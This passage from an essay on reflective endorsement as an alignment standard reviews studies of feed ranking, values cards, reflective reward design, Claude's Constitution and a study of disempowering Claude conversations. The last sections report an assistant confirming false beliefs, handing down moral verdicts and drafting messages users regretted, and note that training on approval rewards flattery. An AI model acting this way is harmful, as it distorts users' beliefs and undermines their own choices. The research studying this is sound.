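Wanting to see more posts of a certain kind is only a rough stand-in for endorsement. As with the question "Do you want this?" in the competitive rower example, someone who says yes may be reporting a drive without approving of it. After a hard day, the woman may truthfully say that she wants more posts mocking her brother's party, and still wish she enjoyed them less. She may also say no to a photograph of a bombed street because it upsets her, yet be glad that she is someone who follows the war.

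People also rate posts one at a time, while a drive to read may only become a problem over a whole evening. A user could want to read each of sixty posts and still regret the hour she spent on them. Like the late-night eater, she would object to how much weight the drive gets, which she can't express by rating a single post.

We could ask a user whether she would weaken her taste for mockery if she could. If she said yes, the feed's designers would still have to work out which posts appeal to that taste. A post that mocks a politician may also be the only one that day to explain his tax plan. Most platforms don't reach this problem, because they rarely observe what people say they want and so rely on engagement instead.

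In the audit, the researchers defined a considered answer as one of three replies, given soon after reading the post, in the middle of a long survey. Giving such a reply takes more thought than tapping on a post, but it allows less time for reflection than Huckleberry Finn had on the raft.

The audit compared feeds at one point in time, so it can't show how much a feed changes its readers. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking affects which accounts people find and follow, and probably what authors write, so over the years it also shapes the newest-first feed they used as a comparison. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on people's hostility toward political opponents within three months. A feed that followed stated wishes could also change people. If it hid the brother's side from the woman for a year, she might then turn down posts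 from that side partly because she no longer knew what its supporters thought.

### Interviews that produce a card

A conversation can reveal the reasons behind a yes or a no. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked a question that a user might ask a chat assistant, and said what the assistant should consider in answering it. One question came from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

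Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them as more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend might look for one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy is a value by this definition, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship.

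The interviewer, GPT-4, therefore asked people what they paid attention to when they made such choices. If a participant answered with a slogan, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, when the participant had last lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. A card is more precise than a single word. "Honesty", for example, became several cards, including one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one, including people who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

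By this definition a slogan is not yet a value, so some of the sorting happens before anyone reflects. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are therefore illusory, because the concern behind a slogan may be compatible with what the other side wants. This is often true, but some people believe a rule binds them regardless of what good it serves. One comparison pairs the rule of following a religious leader's word with the value of helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A devout participant could accept that value and still think it leaves out the point of the rule.

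### Asking which value is wiser

Participants also judged whether one value was wiser than another in a given situation, because the cards alone don't show which value an assistant should act on. Roughly speaking, Klingefjord and colleagues define value *A* as wiser than value *B* for a person in a context *c* if, once the person has learned to choose by *A*, they no longer need *B* in *c*. This could be because *A* makes clear what was important about *B*, or because it balances *B* against something else that matters.

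People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. For example, most participants thought it wiser to help someone put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

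The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows almost never formed a loop, which we might not expect from people who disagree about abortion. To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Each arrow pointing to a value raises its rank, and arrows from highly ranked values raise it more. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following up the referrals. One value, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. As more people took part, it rose in this ranking but slipped slightly by a simple vote count.

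Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

People answering the question about wisdom judge a fictional character, so less of their self-image is at stake than when they are asked whether they approve of their own drives. But the method also lets other people's judgments outrank a person's own. The woman on the bus may care about loyalty to her party, and a majority may agree that a character became wiser by giving up a similar loyalty. Their agreement could help decide how an assistant should talk to the public, which is what Klingefjord and colleagues wanted the graph for. But we can't use it to determine whether her own loyalty is a value or a bias, just as we couldn't use other people's revised gambles to judge the woman who kept hers.

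The stories are the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read a case for the change before they judged it. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. Researchers could test the stories' influence by having the model write an equally persuasive story for the opposite move and showing it to half of the participants. If most of them approved of that move too, the arrow would reflect the writing more than the values.

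Participants chose cards that other people had written about the same question 38.2% of the time, and cards written about a different question 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the rates could also be similar because the cards are agreeable enough to sound wise on almost any question.

Here the designers determined what counted as reflection by choosing a definition of value and a style of interview, and GPT-4 applied their choices in each conversation. The interview can also change people. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Some had probably found words for a concern they already had. Others may have accepted a well-written card because it looked like a record of their own opinion, as people in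 the Swedish park accepted reversed answers in their own handwriting. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking whether people are satisfied with the card, but they might by asking them to describe the value again a month later without showing them the card.

### A separate standard for each person

Other researchers have used a language model to learn what a single person means by a value. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, call their system Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In their larger study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue figure gather apples in a small field that it shared with three others, and said whether it behaved respectfully. The dialogue works like this:

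1. The system sorts recorded scenes into groups by similarity and shows the person a typical scene from each.
2. The person says whether the figure was respectful in each scene, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is going by and suggests others they could consider.
4. The person replies to the guesses and suggestions. If this changes their idea of respect, they can go back to the scenes.
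5. The system finds the new scene that the model is least sure about and asks the person to judge it.
6. The model then judges further scenes for itself, with the whole conversation as its guide.

For the fifth step, the model estimates the probability *p* that the person would call a scene respectful and the probability *q* that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − *q*|. A scene with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system would ask about the first scene.

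After the dialogue, each participant labeled 50 scenes, and Blair and colleagues checked how well the model predicted labels it had not seen. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The table compares the system with a version that left out the reflection and with small neural networks trained on plain labels. Guessing would score 50%.

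| Method | Respect in the field (21 people) | Car accidents (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| The same without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 points in the field and 12 in the car study, but the car study had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. In the field, the dialogue used only four scenes but did better than thirty labels. People there also differed a great deal in what they meant by respect. They used 12 features between them, with one person considering only whether the figure kept to its own quarter and others weighing seven things at once. A network trained on their pooled labels therefore did no better than chance. In the car study, people agreed more, and thirty plain labels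 did much better than a conversation about six dilemmas. The system used GPT-3.5, which was already an old language model at the time, so a newer one might do better.

It is less clear that reflection caused the gains. An earlier paper on the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), explains that the version without reflection used the same person's remarks from before the reflective part of the dialogue. The full version therefore had more of the person's own words, and this extra information might have helped even without reflection.

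Another problem is that people labeled the scenes after the dialogue. If the dialogue had changed what they meant by respect, their earlier remarks would predict the labels less well, whether or not the new idea was an improvement. In interviews afterward, several participants said that the model's guesses and suggestions had led them to revise or widen their definition, though others kept theirs. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflective dialogue. It might be, but a participant who began to care about garbage because the model brought it up may have discovered a concern they already had or acquired a new one. If half of the participants had labeled the scenes before the dialogue and everyone had labeled them again some weeks later, we could tell how much the system had changed people's judgments and whether the changes lasted.

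In this system the person has more control over when to stop, because the dialogue is meant to continue until they say their view is stable. To save time, the studies allowed only one pass through each stage. The language model still chose which alternatives to mention. Unlike a learner that earns more when people approve of liposuction, it had nothing to gain from any particular answer, but its suggestions could still sway people.

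### Reliance that a person would endorse

The dialogue about apples took 16 minutes on average, and few people would have one before asking a chat assistant for help with a spreadsheet. The assistant can instead predict what the person would say. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its chat assistant Claude, sets a standard of this kind.

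Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* applies this standard to how much people rely on the assistant: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

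This is the endorsement test with a prediction in place of the person's answer, applied to a habit of relying on something, which we can treat as a drive like any other. The prediction is easy for the code, because most people who want a working program would be happy to get one. Like the pension fund's guess about members it can't consult, the prediction should be replaced by the person's own answer once they say what they want.

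The woman's apology is a harder case. She might gladly have Claude write a note to her landlord, and be just as glad of help apologizing to her brother because she gets tongue-tied. Or she might think, on reflection, that she ought to put some effort into an apology herself. Her request doesn't show which, and the sentence about reliance doesn't specify how long she has to reflect or what she has to know. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the document, had earlier concluded that people must decide for themselves how much authority to give an idealized version of themselves. But here Claude has to imagine that version of her during a conversation, and Anthropic's training shapes how it does so.

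Anthropic uses other standards besides predicted endorsement. Its constitution says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid being paternalistic. It also draws on what people have generally learned about being good company, and treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive. These standards can override a person's approval, so Claude is not supposed to flatter someone even if they would endorse it. Similarly, Nebel would reject the deferential wife's preference whether or not she endorsed it.

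An assistant that predicts what a person would endorse can also change what they endorse. If the woman lets Claude write to her brother for a year, she may lose confidence in her own letters and endorse the arrangement more firmly than she would have at the start. The constitution says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. That is a sensible aim, given that Anthropic also says its commercial success depends on Claude. We have to look at real conversations to find out whether Claude meets it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may fall short of the constitution.

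### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and to protect users' privacy they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

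- It could distort their picture of reality, for example by confirming that the neighbors are spying on them.
- It could put Claude's moral verdicts in place of their own, as when someone asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the answer.
- It could lead them to act against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and that they would not have written.

Because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these effects. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind each day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,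 and in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

In 0.048% of conversations, people had visibly taken up a distorted belief, and they often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of them had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

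To learn how users rated such conversations, they looked at more than 500,000 others that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that someone had accepted Claude's moral verdict or acted on its advice against their own values, but above average where people had come to believe something false.

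Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings don't show people approving at first and regretting it later. The low ratings come from different conversations than the high ones, and Sharma and colleagues selected those partly by looking for expressions of regret. The ratings therefore show that approval in the moment is a poor guide when someone is handing over a decision, but not how many people who gave a thumbs-up would later take it back. The high ratings for false beliefs are a bigger problem for the endorsement test. Most people who had adopted such beliefs kept believing them, so they might simply approve again if asked to reflect a month later.

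These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences in training. A preference model is a program that learns to score answers as people would, and training steers the assistant toward answers with high scores. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations that invited a disempowering reply. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. So, at least on these prompts, the model did not favor such answers as users apparently do, but training with it would not have made them less common either. Training on thumbs-ups alone would more strongly reward an assistant for telling people what they like to hear.

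The researchers' own standard also involves a view of reflection. Their grading scheme rates Claude best when it helps people clarify their values and offers several perspectives, and it treats someone who regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts as at risk. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to someone is not always harmful, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, some of these people would pass the constitution's test. In one of the more extreme groups of conversations, a man calls Claude his master and asks its permission to make decisions. He might endorse his reliance as sincerely as the deferential wife endorsed hers, and we would learn as little from his approval as from hers.

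Sharma and colleagues propose that researchers interview users and follow them across several conversations, and that assistants check in with people from time to time. With check-ins, Claude could ask people about their reliance instead of predicting it, and developers could check how often its predictions were right. Someone would still have to choose when to ask. An hour after sending the apology, the woman may just be relieved that it's done. By the weekend, her brother may have phoned to thank her or to ask who wrote it, and either call could change her answer.
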